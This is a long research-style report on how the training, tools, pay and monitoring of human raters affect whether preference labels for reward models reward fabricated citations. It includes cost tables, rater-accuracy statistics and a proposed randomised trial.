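| Starting reward model | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With written guidance | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The full protocol brought by far the largest gain, 3.2 points. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labels may only reflect a difference between sets. The full protocol's gain is much too large to be explained that way.

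It is less clear how much of the gain came from checking facts. The protocol also included detailed rules for each type of task and had raters use an AI model to run code. About a third of the project's full dataset was about programming, and the benchmarks covered many abilities besides factual accuracy. So the experiment supports giving raters tools and a strict procedure, but it doesn't isolate the effect on fabrication.

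Liu and colleagues also measured how often different methods reproduced their human-verified labels. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched 81% of these labels, AI models alone matched 75%, and AI models guided by human labels matched 87%. Adding similar human-labelled examples raised the match to 93%. But raters had used AI tools to make the verified labels, which favours methods that also use AI.

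### Time, pay and the cost of a label

Reports about commercial rating work suggest that some raters have little time to check claims. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes tasks for Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, that allowed as little as three minutes for a response. The guidelines called for workers to use their current knowledge or a quick web search and included the line, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Even careful raters who followed these instructions would have let many invented citations pass.

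Deadlines were still a complaint in 2025. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which a rater for the contractor GlobalLogic said her time limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15, during which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. At the 2.53 minutes per claim in Si and colleagues' experiment, checking about six claims would take the full 15 minutes, leaving no time to read the rest of the response.

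Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that these workers earn $16 to $21 an hour. It also quotes Google's reply that the ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google may therefore collect preference labels for training under different conditions.

Advertised pay for AI training work is now often higher. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour on 5 December, based on 3,262 rates that include coding and specialist work. The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* lists rates from $24 to $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance across different platforms.

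The table estimates how many labels a programme could buy for $50,000. It assumes that raters earn $50 an hour, that they take three minutes to read a pair and choose, and that the choice in each pair depends on two claims. Searching is assumed to take 3.5 minutes per claim, somewhat longer than reading the supplied passages took in Si and colleagues' experiment, and reading an AI explanation is assumed to take one minute. The specialist is assumed to earn $150 an hour and search at the same speed. The figures exclude training, management and platform fees.

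| Method | Minutes per pair | Labels per rater-hour | Cost per label | Labels for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 3 | 20 | $2.50 | 20,000 |
| AI explanation | 5 | 12 | $4.17 | 12,000 |
| Rater's own search | 10 | 6 | $8.33 | 6,000 |
| Specialist's search | 10 | 6 | $25.00 | 2,000 |

Checking by search cuts the number of labels by 70%, but it can still be worthwhile for pairs where the right choice depends on a fact. If raters who don't check detect fabrications at a rate below the break-even point, their 20,000 labels would still reward fabrication, whereas searches that raised detection to 80% would reverse that. A few hundred comparisons at that detection rate would be enough to establish the direction of the preference, although training a reward model requires comparisons across many subjects. The 80% is an assumption, so a programme should measure its own raters' detection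 rate before paying for thousands of checks.

Payment also affects whether raters check claims. If the programme pays $2.50 per label, a rater who spends ten minutes on each pair earns $15 an hour, while one who never checks earns $50. Paying by the hour removes that penalty, as long as supervisors don't judge raters by how many pairs they finish.

A programme can also save money by requiring searches only where they could change the label. If the label depends on checkable facts in one pair out of five, the average time falls to 4.4 minutes per label, and $50,000 buys about 13,600 labels, including about 2,700 based on a search. The programme should probably select these pairs itself, because raters who find a citation convincing may not think it needs checking. A simple rule would be to check every pair in which one answer names a source and the other says it could not find one.

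## Qualifying raters and keeping their judgements accurate

A rater who does well in a practice session may return to a personal standard within a month, so a labelling programme has to keep testing its raters. Organisations that mark school and language tests have done this for decades, sometimes with more than a thousand raters on one test. Their research suggests that training makes individual raters more consistent but often leaves some stricter than others. Measuring any one rater's accuracy also takes more test items than one might expect.

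### Consistent raters can still disagree

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied 16 raters who marked essays for an English placement exam at UCLA. Before training, the eight new raters were harsher and less consistent than the eight experienced ones. Training narrowed both gaps. Most raters became more consistent, meaning their own marks became easier to predict, but raters still differed significantly in how harshly they scored. A 1994 study of hers had much the same result.

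Longer training doesn't necessarily solve this. Norway dropped a national writing test in 2006 because teachers' marks were unreliable, then set up a national panel of teachers in 2010, hoping that years of shared training would help. The panel held seven workshops of two or three days in the first two years, then two a year. For *Teachers as raters*, Skar and Jølle (2017) had eight randomly chosen members, who had served for two to five years, mark the same 50 texts on six scales. Their average marks ranged from 2.57 to 3.04 on a scale from 0 to 5. The differences were consistent enough to divide the eight raters into more than five levels of severity.

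Interviews suggested that one reason was that some raters knew the standard but disagreed with it. The panel had official example texts with agreed marks, but one rater said he didn't always follow those marks when they were more lenient than his own. Another said her marks often differed from the official ones, sometimes by two points. Explaining the standard to these raters again would probably not have helped.

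In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues (2020) trained 11 teachers in Sweden to mark a speaking test for sixth-grade pupils. Each teacher received a personal summary of how strict or lenient their marks were, heard lectures on assessment, and compared marks with colleagues in small groups. Afterwards the teachers ranked pupils more consistently, but they differed more in how strictly they marked.

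In *Re-training writing raters online*, Knoch, Read and von Randow (2007) compared online and face-to-face training and found that both made raters more alike in how severely they scored. But Eckes, a researcher in language testing, cites a study in which differences in severity within groups of raters persisted for three years.

Raters can label preferences consistently without labelling them accurately. A rater who always chooses the answer with an invented citation is perfectly consistent, so a programme that measures only consistency could approve the raters who do the most to reward fabrication.

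### Comparing ways to train raters

Cheaper forms of training seem to work about as well as expensive ones. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (2014), Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced raters to two versions of frame-of-reference training. Raters in one version studied examples alone and met a trainer twice, while those in the other discussed the examples in groups. The 62 who finished then marked the same 50 essays in four areas, and Raczynski counted how often their marks matched the experts'.

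Most of the raters who worked alone finished training in six hours, while the discussion groups took nine. Both sets of raters matched the experts roughly 70–75% of the time, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between them. By Raczynski's calculation, it had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and only about one in three after allowing for raters having trained in six separate groups.

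The difficulty of the essay mattered more than the type of training. When raters marked how well an essay was organised, those who had trained alone matched the experts about 80% of the time if all four experts had independently given the same mark, but 69% of the time if the experts had differed by a point. For raters who had trained in groups, the figure fell from 83% to 66%. This steeper fall was the only significant difference between the two kinds of training. Discussion therefore gave raters no advantage on the harder essays, where it might have seemed most useful.

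Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers (2010) reached a similar conclusion in a study of 120 experienced raters. One group trained and worked online from separate locations, another trained online at a scoring centre, and a third trained in person. Each rater then marked 400 essays. Online training was considerably faster, and the researchers found no clear difference in the quality of the marks. They matched the groups on age, education and experience but did not assign people at random, so some other difference between the groups may have hidden an effect. Still, a labelling programme with raters in many places has little reason to bring them together for training.

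Training improved raters' accuracy more than the experience they gained afterwards did. In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis had 20 experienced English teachers mark recorded answers from a speaking test, once before training and three times after it, over about three weeks. In the first session they had only marked examples to guide them, but their severity and consistency already met the usual standard for such tests. Training brought their marks closer to the reference scores, and the later sessions, which gave them no feedback, brought them only slightly closer.

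The more accurate raters in that study went back to the examples more often and took longer to decide. This is a reason to keep graded examples on the rater's screen and not to reward speed, though it doesn't prove that slower work caused better marks. Davis also found a small correlation between successive marks, so what a rater has just seen may influence the next judgement. A programme should mix different kinds of pairs rather than show raters a long run of fabrications.

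#### What the missing control groups hide

None of the studies described so far in this section had an untrained group. Cushing Weigle, Sundqvist and colleagues, and Davis tested the same raters before and after training. Raczynski, Wolfe and colleagues, and Knoch and colleagues compared one form of training with another, while Skar and Jølle measured their panel once, after years of training. Some of the improvement in the before-and-after studies could have come from marking more work, and two forms of training that produced similar results could both have had no effect. *Effects of Rater Training on Raters' Severity, Consistency, and Biased Interactions* (Sugita, 2012) did include untrained raters, but with only five raters in each group, it is too small to settle whether training helps.

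The case for training therefore still rests mainly on the controlled experiments with performance ratings. Medical educators, who train senior doctors to judge students' work with real patients, are similarly cautious. In *Guidelines*, a 2017 paper on observing clinical skills, Kogan, Hatala and colleagues recommend training observers to use common standards, but rate that recommendation as moderate. They say the best way to train observers is not yet known. They make a strong recommendation to choose observers for their own clinical skill, which is close to Coyne's advice to choose raters who know the subject.

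### Rater accuracy in a working test programme

The best evidence on monitoring comes from routine test scoring rather than an experiment. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) analyses an American test of English that about 1.7 million school students took in 2017. Raters marked short written answers 0, 1 or 2. To qualify, they had two attempts to match the experts' marks on at least 70% of a set of ten answers, and any mark that was two points out failed the set. Once qualified, they were monitored using answers that experts had already marked, which made up 5% of the answers each rater saw.

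The seeded items received 644,670 marks from 1,329 raters. On average, a mark was 0.15 points from the experts', so raters must have matched the experts exactly at least about 85% of the time. Accuracy varied little among raters or among the 98 teams. The Norwegian teachers varied far more in severity, perhaps because their scale was harder to apply and they did not have to pass a test first.

Raters' overall accuracy did not change over the weeks, but individual raters varied significantly from day to day. Drift, a change in a rater's standard over time, may therefore not show up in a programme's overall accuracy, because some raters improve as others get worse. Raters on the evening shift were slightly less accurate than those on the day shift, and people working from home were as accurate as those in an office.

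Scores on the qualifying test predicted raters' later accuracy, but education and scoring experience did not. This is good evidence for testing raters instead of relying on their CVs. Anyone with a degree can probably learn to mark a child's paragraph, but preference work still needs specialists to check obscure citations, and a programme should test those specialists too.

Some answers were much harder to mark than others, so two raters' scores are comparable only if their seeded items were equally hard. A rater whose items included six obscure citations may look worse than an equally good rater whose items included two.

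### Estimating severity and adjusting for it

If a student's mark depends on which rater happened to read the essay, a test programme can estimate each rater's severity and correct for it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) explains that a facet is anything in the testing situation that affects scores systematically, such as the student, the task or the rater. The model gives each of them a number on a common scale. Skar and Jølle used this version:

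log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = B − D − E − C − F<sub>k</sub>

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that a text receives a mark of k rather than the mark just below it. B is the student's ability, D is the difficulty of the task, E is the difficulty of the quality being marked (such as punctuation), C is the rater's severity, and F<sub>k</sub> is the difficulty of reaching mark k from the mark below. Software finds the values that best fit all the marks at once.

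The severity estimates for the Norwegian teachers ran from −0.60 for the most lenient to 0.34 for the most severe, a gap of 0.94. Suppose the most lenient rater is equally likely to give a text a 3 or a 4. Under the model, if the most severe rater gives that text one of those two marks, the chance that it is a 4 is only 28%.

The program can separate raters' harshness from writers' ability only if raters mark some of the same texts. If one rater marks only the texts from one school and nobody else marks them, low marks could mean a harsh rater or weak writers. With shared texts, the program can identify the harsher raters and estimate the mark an average rater would have given.

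This adjustment has two weaknesses. Raczynski points out that a severe rater may still have marked a particular essay correctly, in which case the adjustment makes that mark less accurate. He prefers to use the estimates to decide which marks an expert should review. The model also measures severity against the other raters, so if all of them are too lenient, the adjustment doesn't correct that error.

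An average can also hide a bias in one area. One of the Norwegian raters was close to average in overall severity, but gave higher marks than the model predicted for content and structure and lower marks for spelling and punctuation. Similarly, a preference rater could have a respectable accuracy score and still strongly favour confident answers.

### A term for each rater's leaning towards confident answers

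Severity itself hardly matters when raters only compare two answers. The useful equivalent is a number for how much a rater favours confident wording, whatever the quality of the answer. A developer can add it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)) = (r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>) + λ(k<sub>A</sub> − k<sub>B</sub>)

Here r is an answer's score, k is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for an abstention, and λ is the rater's leaning toward confident answers. A positive λ makes the rater more likely to choose a confident answer, whether it is true or invented. A rater with a λ of zero judges only by quality.

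Seeded items make λ easy to estimate. Suppose a programme uses equal numbers of two kinds of pair, one with an abstention and an invented citation, the other with an abstention and a correct citation. Assume also that the better answer has the same advantage, g, in both kinds. The log odds of choosing the confident answer are then λ − g when its citation is invented and λ + g when its citation is correct. So λ is the average of the two log odds, and g is half the difference between them. The table applies this to three imaginary raters.

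| Rater | Chooses the invented citation | Chooses the correct citation | Right choices overall | Leaning (λ) | Discrimination (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 90% | 65% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 30% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.85 |
| Chloe | 10% | 40% | 65% | −1.30 | 0.90 |

Ana and Chloe have the same overall accuracy and tell good answers from bad ones equally well, but Ana should be slower to accept a citation and Chloe should be slower to reject one. Ben doesn't lean either way, but he needs to get better at finding out which citations are real.

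Without seeded items, the formula has the same weakness as the severity estimates. If every rater's λ rose by one and every confident answer's score fell by one, the formula would predict the same choices. Ordinary labels can therefore show that Ana favours confidence more than Ben does, but not whether both favour it too much. Determining that requires items with known answers and the assumption that g is the same for both kinds of pair.

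A developer could also fit λ for each rater along with the reward model, then leave λ out when scoring new answers. This approach would be experimental. It would lower the scores of all confident answers by the same amount, including correct ones, so the developer would still need raters who recognise fabrications.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, have tested a related idea on labels from ordinary chatbot users. Their formula gives each user an attentiveness between 0 and 1:

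P(user prefers A) = 0.5 + attentiveness × (p − 0.5)

Here p is the share of all people who would prefer answer A. If p is 0.8, a fully attentive user chooses A 80% of the time, a half-attentive one 65%, and an inattentive one 50%. The two answers come from models of different strength, so users who consistently choose the stronger model's answer are probably paying attention. Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness from these choices and keep only the labels from attentive users, which improved the models they trained.

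This is a clever way to find careless raters without seeded items, but it would not find Ana. The formula is built on the assumption that every bad rater answers at random some of the time, whereas Ana pays attention and has a bias. If the stronger model also happened to sound more confident, her bias would make her look especially attentive.

### A monitoring routine

The testing programmes' methods can be adapted to preference labels in five steps.

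1. **Test raters before they start.** A set of ten pairs is too short when there are only two possible choices. Someone who guesses would get at least seven right 17% of the time, and would pass 31% of the time if allowed two attempts. With 40 pairs and a pass mark of 30, a guesser would pass about once in 900 attempts. The set should contain 20 inventions and 20 correct answers, with a minimum of perhaps 13 on each. Otherwise a rater could pass by getting all 20 of one kind right and guessing on the rest.
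2. **Mix seeded items into ordinary work.** They must look like everything else, and raters should not see the same ones repeatedly. The American test programme had 15,087 seeded answers for 432 questions, or about 35 per question. A labelling programme can write its own from documents it holds, again with both kinds of pair.
3. **Give feedback.** In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, raters learned how accurate they had been on 16 seeded essays as they worked. Feedback uses up an item for that rater, so a programme should keep some seeded items without feedback to measure accuracy. The feedback should cover both kinds of error.
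4. **Retrain according to the kind of error.** Ana and Chloe need practice pairs with feedback, chosen to correct their leanings. Ben may need a better way to search for sources. A rater who knows the citation is false and chooses it anyway may, like some of the Norwegian teachers, disagree with the standard, so a supervisor should ask before assigning another course.
5. **Remove a rater only after repeated poor results.** New raters need particular patience. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2022) followed 30 beginners through four rounds of a certification course that lasted a semester, and found that their performance did not improve in a straight line. A bad second or third round may be part of learning.

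Supervisors can also review a sample of ordinary work. In the American programme, a second rater independently marked 15% of answers, and supervisors used the disagreements, along with the seeded items, to decide whose marks to check. For preference labels, supervisors should use disagreement only as a reason to review, not to decide who was right, because the rater who disagrees may be the one who looked up the citation.

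### What 40 seeded items can show

Suppose a rater makes the right choice on 30 of 40 seeded items, or 75%. The standard error is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 40, or about 6.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so the rater's real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 88%. A rater at 62% might need retraining, while one at 88% would be excellent.

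The estimate for each kind of pair is even less precise. If 20 of the items are inventions, a score of 75% on those has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. To reduce the margin to five points, a programme would need about 290 items of that kind.

| Seeded items | Margin around a score of 75% | Ordinary workload at 5% seeding |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±19 points | 400 labels |
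| 40 | ±13 points | 800 labels |
| 100 | ±8 points | 2,000 labels |
| 290 | ±5 points | 5,800 labels |

A rater who searches for sources might label six pairs an hour, as in the earlier cost estimate. At that rate, the rater would need about 133 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work, to see 40 seeded items. If their judgements started to drift in the first week, the programme might not notice for a month. Raising the share of seeded items to 20% for new raters cuts the wait to about 33 hours. However, the programme then pays for many labels that it can't use as new training data.

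Drift in a single rater is even harder to detect than low accuracy, because it means comparing two uncertain scores. If a rater scores 75% on one block of 40 items and 60% on the next, the 15-point fall could easily be chance. Drift across the whole workforce is much easier to detect, because a hundred raters who each judge 40 different items produce 4,000 results, which reduces the margin of error to about 1.3 points. A programme should check the combined results every week and expect individual results to take longer to become informative.

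Ignoring this uncertainty could remove many adequate raters. If every rater is truly 75% accurate and the programme removes anyone who scores below 65% on a block of 40 items, about 5% of raters would fail each block by chance, and about 43% would fail at least once in ten blocks. If removal required two failures in a row, such a rater would have only about a 0.3% chance of failing both blocks in any given pair. A rater whose true accuracy is 55% would still fail both about three-quarters of the time.

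These calculations treat every item as equally hard and every day as alike. Since neither is true, the real margins are probably somewhat wider.

### Removing raters can change the result

Removing raters can change a dataset's verdicts as well as reduce its noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and looked for raters who gave very different scores to prompts with similar meanings. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

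The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. Removing inconsistent raters to reduce random noise would therefore also make a programme's harm standard stricter, perhaps unintentionally.

It is unclear whether the new verdicts are better. The researchers tend to trust consistent raters more, but someone who gives every prompt a score of 100 is perfectly consistent. People who rate most prompts near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which may explain part of the 13-point gap. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

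The 18.6% figure concerns harm ratings, so it doesn't predict how many preference labels would change in a fabrication programme, but the danger is similar. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters choose an invented citation over an abstention 80% of the time, and the other 30, who check sources, choose it 20% of the time. The invented citation wins 62% of comparisons. If the programme removes the 30 for disagreeing with the majority, that rises to 80%. If it uses seeded items and removes the 70, the rate falls to 20%, but the programme loses most of its raters.

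Removing raters for inconsistency is also a poor policy, because inconsistency is so common that a strict rule would leave few people to do the work. In the harm data, the typical rater gave clearly different scores to about 37% of the similar prompts they saw. In a second dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the figure was 56%. The researchers also found that raters' demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little of their inconsistency, so a programme can't avoid the problem by hiring a different type of person.

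Raters are sometimes inconsistent because of the question. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. Perhaps nobody has a stable opinion of such an exchange. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend leaving out such ratings or giving them less weight, and rewriting questions that raters misunderstand. For the lichen pair, asking separately whether the paper exists and which answer is better might reduce inconsistency more than replacing the rater would.

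A programme that removes a rater can also lose expertise it can't easily replace. If only three raters know anything about lichens, removing one for poor results on legal questions would be a mistake. The programme could restrict that rater to botany, or give their other labels less weight.

Finally, the programme has to decide what to do with the labels a removed rater has already produced. At 5% seeding, each block of 40 seeded items covers about 760 ordinary labels, so two failed blocks cover about 1,520. Replacing them all would cost about $12,700 at the earlier estimate of $8.33 for a label based on a search. It would be cheaper to start with pairs in which one answer names a source and the other abstains, because those labels are the most likely to reward fabrication.

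## Testing whether trained labellers give better preference data

No published randomised trial appears to have trained some raters to judge factual answers, left others untrained, and compared the two groups' preference labels. The closest experiment trained people to compare routes in a computer game. Some other studies trained raters to find unsupported claims but had no untrained group. Others gave people a warning or a search engine but no training.

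Many projects may not treat training as something to study. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of papers about datasets, found that raters received training in only 18% of cases and feedback in 8%, although it assumes that many more projects provided both without reporting it. Projects that train every rater can't measure the effect of training because they have no untrained raters for comparison. For the preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), every rater first completed ten practice tasks, and a group of tasks could move on to the main collection only after raters had passed at least 85% of its attention tests. The attention tests screen out careless raters, but they can't show whether practice improved the labels.

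### Teaching people a rule for comparing routes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to learn one of two rules for stating preferences, or neither. Everyone first learned a delivery game played on a grid. A van loses a point for an ordinary move, gains a point for a coin, earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants then compared pairs of short routes, most three moves long.

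The first rule, partial return, is to choose the route with the higher "score so far", the points the van has earned by the end of the route shown. The second, regret, is to choose the route with the higher "biggest possible final score", which adds the most the van could still earn from there. One van may have the higher score so far because it turned back for a coin, while another has the higher possible final score because it drove straight towards its destination.

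Participants practised calculating the score they had been taught, studied a worked example, and labelled two sets of six practice pairs with feedback. Ten people in each group then labelled 50 new pairs without feedback. The researchers also tried three variations. One displayed the relevant score beside each route without telling participants to use it. Another changed only the question on the screen. In the third, participants learned the rule in the delivery game, then labelled pairs from a space game with different rewards. The table shows how often participants' choices matched each rule.

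| What the researchers changed | Score so far: control | Score so far: changed | Possible final score: control | Possible final score: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained participants, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained participants, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

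In the same game, training moved labels towards whichever rule participants had learned. The 21.8-point gain for the simpler rule is convincing, but the 6.6-point gain for the other is less so. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found both statistically significant, but their tests treated each label as independent. If labels from the same person have a correlation of even 0.05, 500 labels from ten people carry about as much information as 145 independent ones, and the 6.6-point gain could be due to chance.

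Two other features of the experiment make the effect of training harder to isolate. The trained groups also saw a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Rewording the question without any training produced a gain of 10.4 points for the simpler rule, so the wording may account for part of the trained group's larger gain. The researchers also excluded people who failed comprehension or attention checks: 9 of 19 from the control group, 9 of 19 from the group taught the simpler rule, and 1 of 11 from the other trained group. The remaining people in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

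#### Why better labels didn't always produce better rewards

The researchers next fitted a reward function to each group's labels and tested how well a van following that function would play. Training in the possible-final-score rule led to near-optimal play more often, but training in the simpler rule did not, even though it had changed the labels more.

The choice of pairs seems to be partly responsible. If both routes last three moves, adding one point to the value of every move raises both scores equally, so the labels can't show whether that extra point is wrong. But with the extra point, the van might earn more by driving around forever than by finishing. Comparisons with a route that ends early can show whether the point is wrong, but the dataset had too few of the right kind. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one route reached the destination early, the simpler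 rule produced near-optimal behaviour more often.

Preference data could have a similar gap. If raters compared abstentions only with invented citations, even perfect labels would give the reward model no direct evidence of how much better a correct citation is than an abstention.

#### What carried over to a new game

Only the simpler rule changed people's labels in the space game. Participants taught the harder rule had more trouble staying focused (2.4 versus 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated themselves worse at working out the score (4.6 versus 6.0 out of 7). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder rule and then a second game tired them out. The control group also already followed the harder rule 72.9% of the time, which left less room for training to improve the labels.

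The learned rewards improved for both rules in the new game, even the one whose labels hadn't changed. The researchers judged these improvements by comparing curves, not with a statistical test, and each group had only ten people. The results on learned rewards are therefore much weaker evidence than the clear change in labels for the simpler rule.

#### How far the game is from judging facts

The game is relevant to preference labelling because it shows that training can change how people use what they know when they choose. In the original game, participants taught the simpler rule followed it about three-quarters of the time, although their average agreement with it was only 4.2 out of 7. A labelling programme similarly has to change the choices of raters who know that a citation is false but still prefer the response containing it.

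The game doesn't test whether training helps people find out what is true. Participants had learned the value of every object on the map and could see both routes in full, and the experimenters could calculate the right label for every pair. The closest equivalent would be showing labellers a lichen pair beside a journal's table of contents that proves the paper doesn't exist. In addition, the two rules differ only when people judge a sequence of decisions, and most preference labels for language models concern a single answer.

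The result from displaying scores may be more useful for factual work than the result from training. Showing people the relevant number raised agreement with the two rules by 26.7 and 19.9 points. Training in the same game raised it by 21.8 and 6.6 points, although the two experiments used different people and different pairs. Showing raters a verified fact might also change their choices, which is a reason to test training and checking separately.

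### Training raters to find unsupported claims

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 raters on a task much closer to fact-checking. The raters read a question, an AI answer and a reference text, then marked each sentence of the answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. The training had two rounds, and the researchers gave detailed feedback when they saw systematic errors.

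After both rounds, individual raters were right about 77% of the time. When two raters agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers don't report accuracy before training or for an untrained group, so these figures don't show whether the training helped. Trained raters can still make many mistakes even when they have the reference texts, which averaged about 9,300 characters here and ran as long as 94,000.

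The 89% also suggests that the raters shared some errors. If two raters are each right 77% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, they should be right about 92% of the time when they agree. With four labels, the figure should usually be higher, because two mistaken raters would often choose different wrong labels.

Besides training their raters, Chen and colleagues collected up to six votes per sentence in the first part of the work. They then removed several low-performing raters and collected three votes per sentence for the rest of the work.

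Their standard also differs from truth. In one example from the guidelines, an answer describes Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer, but the article doesn't give his title. Raters had to mark the sentence "not mentioned" even if they knew the title was correct. That rule is sensible for checking whether an answer stays within its source, but not for checking whether a claim is true.

#### Labels before and after experience

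Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, trained models on labels that raters gave before and after gaining experience. They had 25 raters identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each rater labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

Models did slightly better with the later labels. With 30 labelled examples in the prompt, a model's overlap with the test labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536, where 1 is a perfect match. For a smaller model fine-tuned on the labels, the overlap rose from 0.268 to 0.275.

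These gains don't show that the later labels were more accurate, because the test labels came from the same raters' work midway through the project. If the raters had settled into a habit by then, their final labels would match the test labels better whether the habit was right or wrong. Agreement between raters barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327, while their confidence in their answers rose. A trial of factual labels can avoid this problem by testing models against checked facts.

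### Random assignment to a warning or a search

Two experiments used random assignment to test simpler ways of helping people judge factual answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 AI answers each. Some were accurate, and others contained minor or major fabrications. Half the participants saw a warning under every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

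The warning made invented answers seem less accurate but didn't significantly change ratings of true ones. This result is better for warnings than research on performance ratings and news headlines would suggest. But the effect was very small, and some inventions were easy to doubt, such as one that described something white as "a brilliant shade of neon green". The warning also led people to click "dislike" more often but had little effect on how often they clicked "like".

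*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy ratings from 560 people in three groups. One group saw only the answers, one saw three search results beside each answer, and one ran their own searches. The table shows each group's average rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Help given | True answers | Minor inventions | Major inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
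| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Searching improved people's judgement rather than just making them more suspicious. Those who searched for themselves rated true answers higher and fabrications lower, and the gap between true answers and minor fabrications grew from 0.32 to 0.74 points. People who were given search results also became more doubtful of fabrications, but no more confident in the true answers.

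About 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer, which is much better than a rater could expect for the lichen question. Participants in both experiments also rated answers one at a time, so they never chose between a made-up answer and an admission of not knowing. Still, the results suggest that a trial should fairly test whether warnings and searches can match full training.

### A design for the missing trial

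The trial would randomly assign raters to six groups, made by combining three kinds of training with two ways of working.

| Training | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Choose from the text alone | Search, then choose |
| Error training | Choose from the text alone | Search, then choose |
| Frame-of-reference training | Choose from the text alone | Search, then choose |

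Every rater would receive the same written instructions, including the rule that an invented source is worse than an abstention, and would see the same question on the screen. Otherwise, the effect of clear instructions could look like an effect of training. All three kinds of training would last two hours. Untrained raters would spend that time comparing answers for writing style. Raters in error training would learn how fluent answers can sway them and see how often they had chosen confident answers during practice. Those in frame-of-reference training would practise with the five-answer ranking and learn which choice was right and why.

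#### Questions and answers

The researchers would write obscure questions from documents they hold, so that they know the right answers. They should use fabrications that models produced without being asked to, because those produced on request can be unrealistically easy to recognise. Chen and colleagues found that a trained detector scored 0.996 out of 1 on a benchmark of deliberately prompted fabrications, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two benchmarks of natural ones. Human raters may not show the same gap, but there is little reason to risk using prompted fabrications.

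Each claim would appear in a confident and a hedged version that differ only in the words expressing doubt. The version of each question would vary between raters, and no rater would see the same question twice. The warning experiment by Nahar and colleagues rotated its true and invented answers in this way, which prevents an easy topic from favouring one type of answer.

Each rater would label 120 pairs. Forty would compare a confident invention with an abstention, and another 40 would compare a confident correct answer with an abstention. The remaining 40 would cover the other eight pairings of the five answers, five pairs each. Half the questions would come from subjects the training had not covered. Raters would also say whether they believed each claim, so the researchers could calculate discrimination (d') separately from choices.

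A month later, the raters would label 80 new pairs, 40 of each main type. If the benefit disappeared within a month, a programme would have to keep retraining its raters. Some of the new answers should come from a newer model, to test whether the raters had learned to spot only the old model's faults.

The main analysis should include everyone the researchers assigned to a group, even people who do badly. A labelling programme may later dismiss such raters, but removing them from the trial would make the groups less comparable, as the exclusions from the delivery game may have done.

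#### Training models on the labels

The researchers would then fit a separate reward model to each group's labels, using the same starting model, pairs and number of labels. Liu and colleagues also started from one reward model when they compared three labelling methods. They noted that a difference of 0.1 points on their benchmarks could be due to randomness in training. To measure that randomness, the researchers could repeat each fit ten times, each time with a different random selection of raters.

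The researchers would use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same language model. They would then test each copy on new questions, some that the starting model usually gets right and some that it cannot answer correctly, and count the correct answers, invented answers and abstentions for each kind of question. They should also repeat the comparison with equal labelling budgets, because raters who check claims produce fewer labels for the same money.

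### What would count as failure

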